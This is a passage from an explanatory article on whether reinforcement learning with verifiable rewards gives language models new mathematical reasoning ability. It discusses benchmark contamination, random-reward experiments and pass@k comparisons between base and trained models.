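The weak result on new problems suggests that the model may have seen the old ones in training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could complete the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that a mismatched prompt format probably made the starting score too low, so some of the gain may come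 from the model adapting to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly object that if reinforcement learning is supposed to improve reasoning, it should at least beat a base model with a good prompt, which needs no extra training.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that its own training problems don't appear in the listed training sources of Qwen2.5-Math, but this doesn't rule out that the model had memorised the test problems. Contamination can't be the whole explanation, though, if random rewards also work on other models, and there is some evidence that they do. *Checking the Checkers* describes gains outside the Qwen family, which some researchers attribute to the strength of the starting model.

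*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens, with rewards decided by coin toss. The effects of training were very different depending on whether the random tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper attributes this to the instruction bringing out mathematical behaviour the model already has, which some random updates then reinforce. It proposes using random rewards to measure such dormant ability.

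Random rewards can also raise scores, so a higher score after RLVR doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned a new skill or that the reward was useful. Correct rewards may still work differently, since they did better than random ones on new problems and on other models.

### Counting what a model can solve in many attempts

To separate new ability from better use of old ability, researchers count the problems a model can solve if it gets many attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

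1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and the trained model solves one 90% of the time and the other never.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 99.9% |
| Trained | 45% | 50% |

The trained model scores more than four times as high as the base model with one attempt, but the base model takes the lead at k = 7 attempts. With 64 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only one.

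Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Base models also gave reasonable probabilities to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes models find existing solutions more reliably but lose the ability to solve some problems they could solve before. Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger one, by contrast enabled models to solve new problems.

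A model with hundreds of attempts could guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues checked by hand the traces that led to right answers on the hardest problems. For school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 problems. For AIME 2024, it had one for five of six, excluding an ambiguous case. In programming, lucky guesses are unlikely because a solution has to pass a set of tests. So luck alone does not explain the crossing, although the hand-checked AIME sample is tiny.

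Guessing still matters when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would solve about 23% of the problems. In Zhang's experiment, the base model gave 9.4 different answers in 16 attempts, compared with 8.0 for the trained model, so it had more chances to reach the right answer by luck. The two models scored about the same only at k = 256, with 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the trained one. Zhang and colleagues did not check those traces by hand, so the base model's share of genuine solutions could be lower.

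The mixed model from the same experiment complicates the conclusion Yue and colleagues drew. When the base model used the trained model's tokens at the points of disagreement, it solved 67.5% of the problems in 256 attempts, 6.1 percentage points more than the trained model alone (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). The mixed model's lead over the base model alone was about as large but could be due to chance. A trained model's results on its own can therefore understate the value of what it learned, because training also made its responses less varied. Each attempt by the mixed model takes more compute, because both models must run at every step.

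Other researchers claim that reinforcement learning does add new abilities when it is prolonged (*ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) or follows a planned sequence of problems (*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2026). These claims are compatible with Yue's measurements, which cover the methods and training lengths of early 2025. Yue and colleagues themselves recommend longer training and more exploration to get past the limit.

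Part of the dispute is about how many attempts (k) the base model should get before a problem counts as beyond its ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would contain a correct solution, so "the base model could already do it" means little without a limit on k. If a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it completes the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model completes it 36% of the time. The base model could already get each step right, but at k = 1,024 it would solve such problems only about 0.1% of the time. Most people would call the result a new ability, even though training only made correct steps more likely.

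This matters most in hard mathematics, where style explains too little of the improvement. Zhang's trained model nearly doubled its accuracy on AIME. Giving the base model the trained model's characteristic opening recovered about a third of that gain at best, and inserting the trained model's reflection words by rule made the base model worse. Giving a final answer more often also explains only a small part of the gain. About 12% of the base model's AIME responses had no final answer, and if those had been right as often as the rest, its accuracy would have risen by only 1.4 points. The remaining gain came from many choices that depended on the problem.

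These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the finer-grained tests used much smaller ones. A system of any size that proves a theorem nobody had proved before must be doing more than imitating how a proof looks. But such a proof wouldn't show how much of the ability came from pretraining, from imitating other models or from reward. To find out, researchers would need to give the system's base model many attempts at problems whose answers it could neither guess nor remember.
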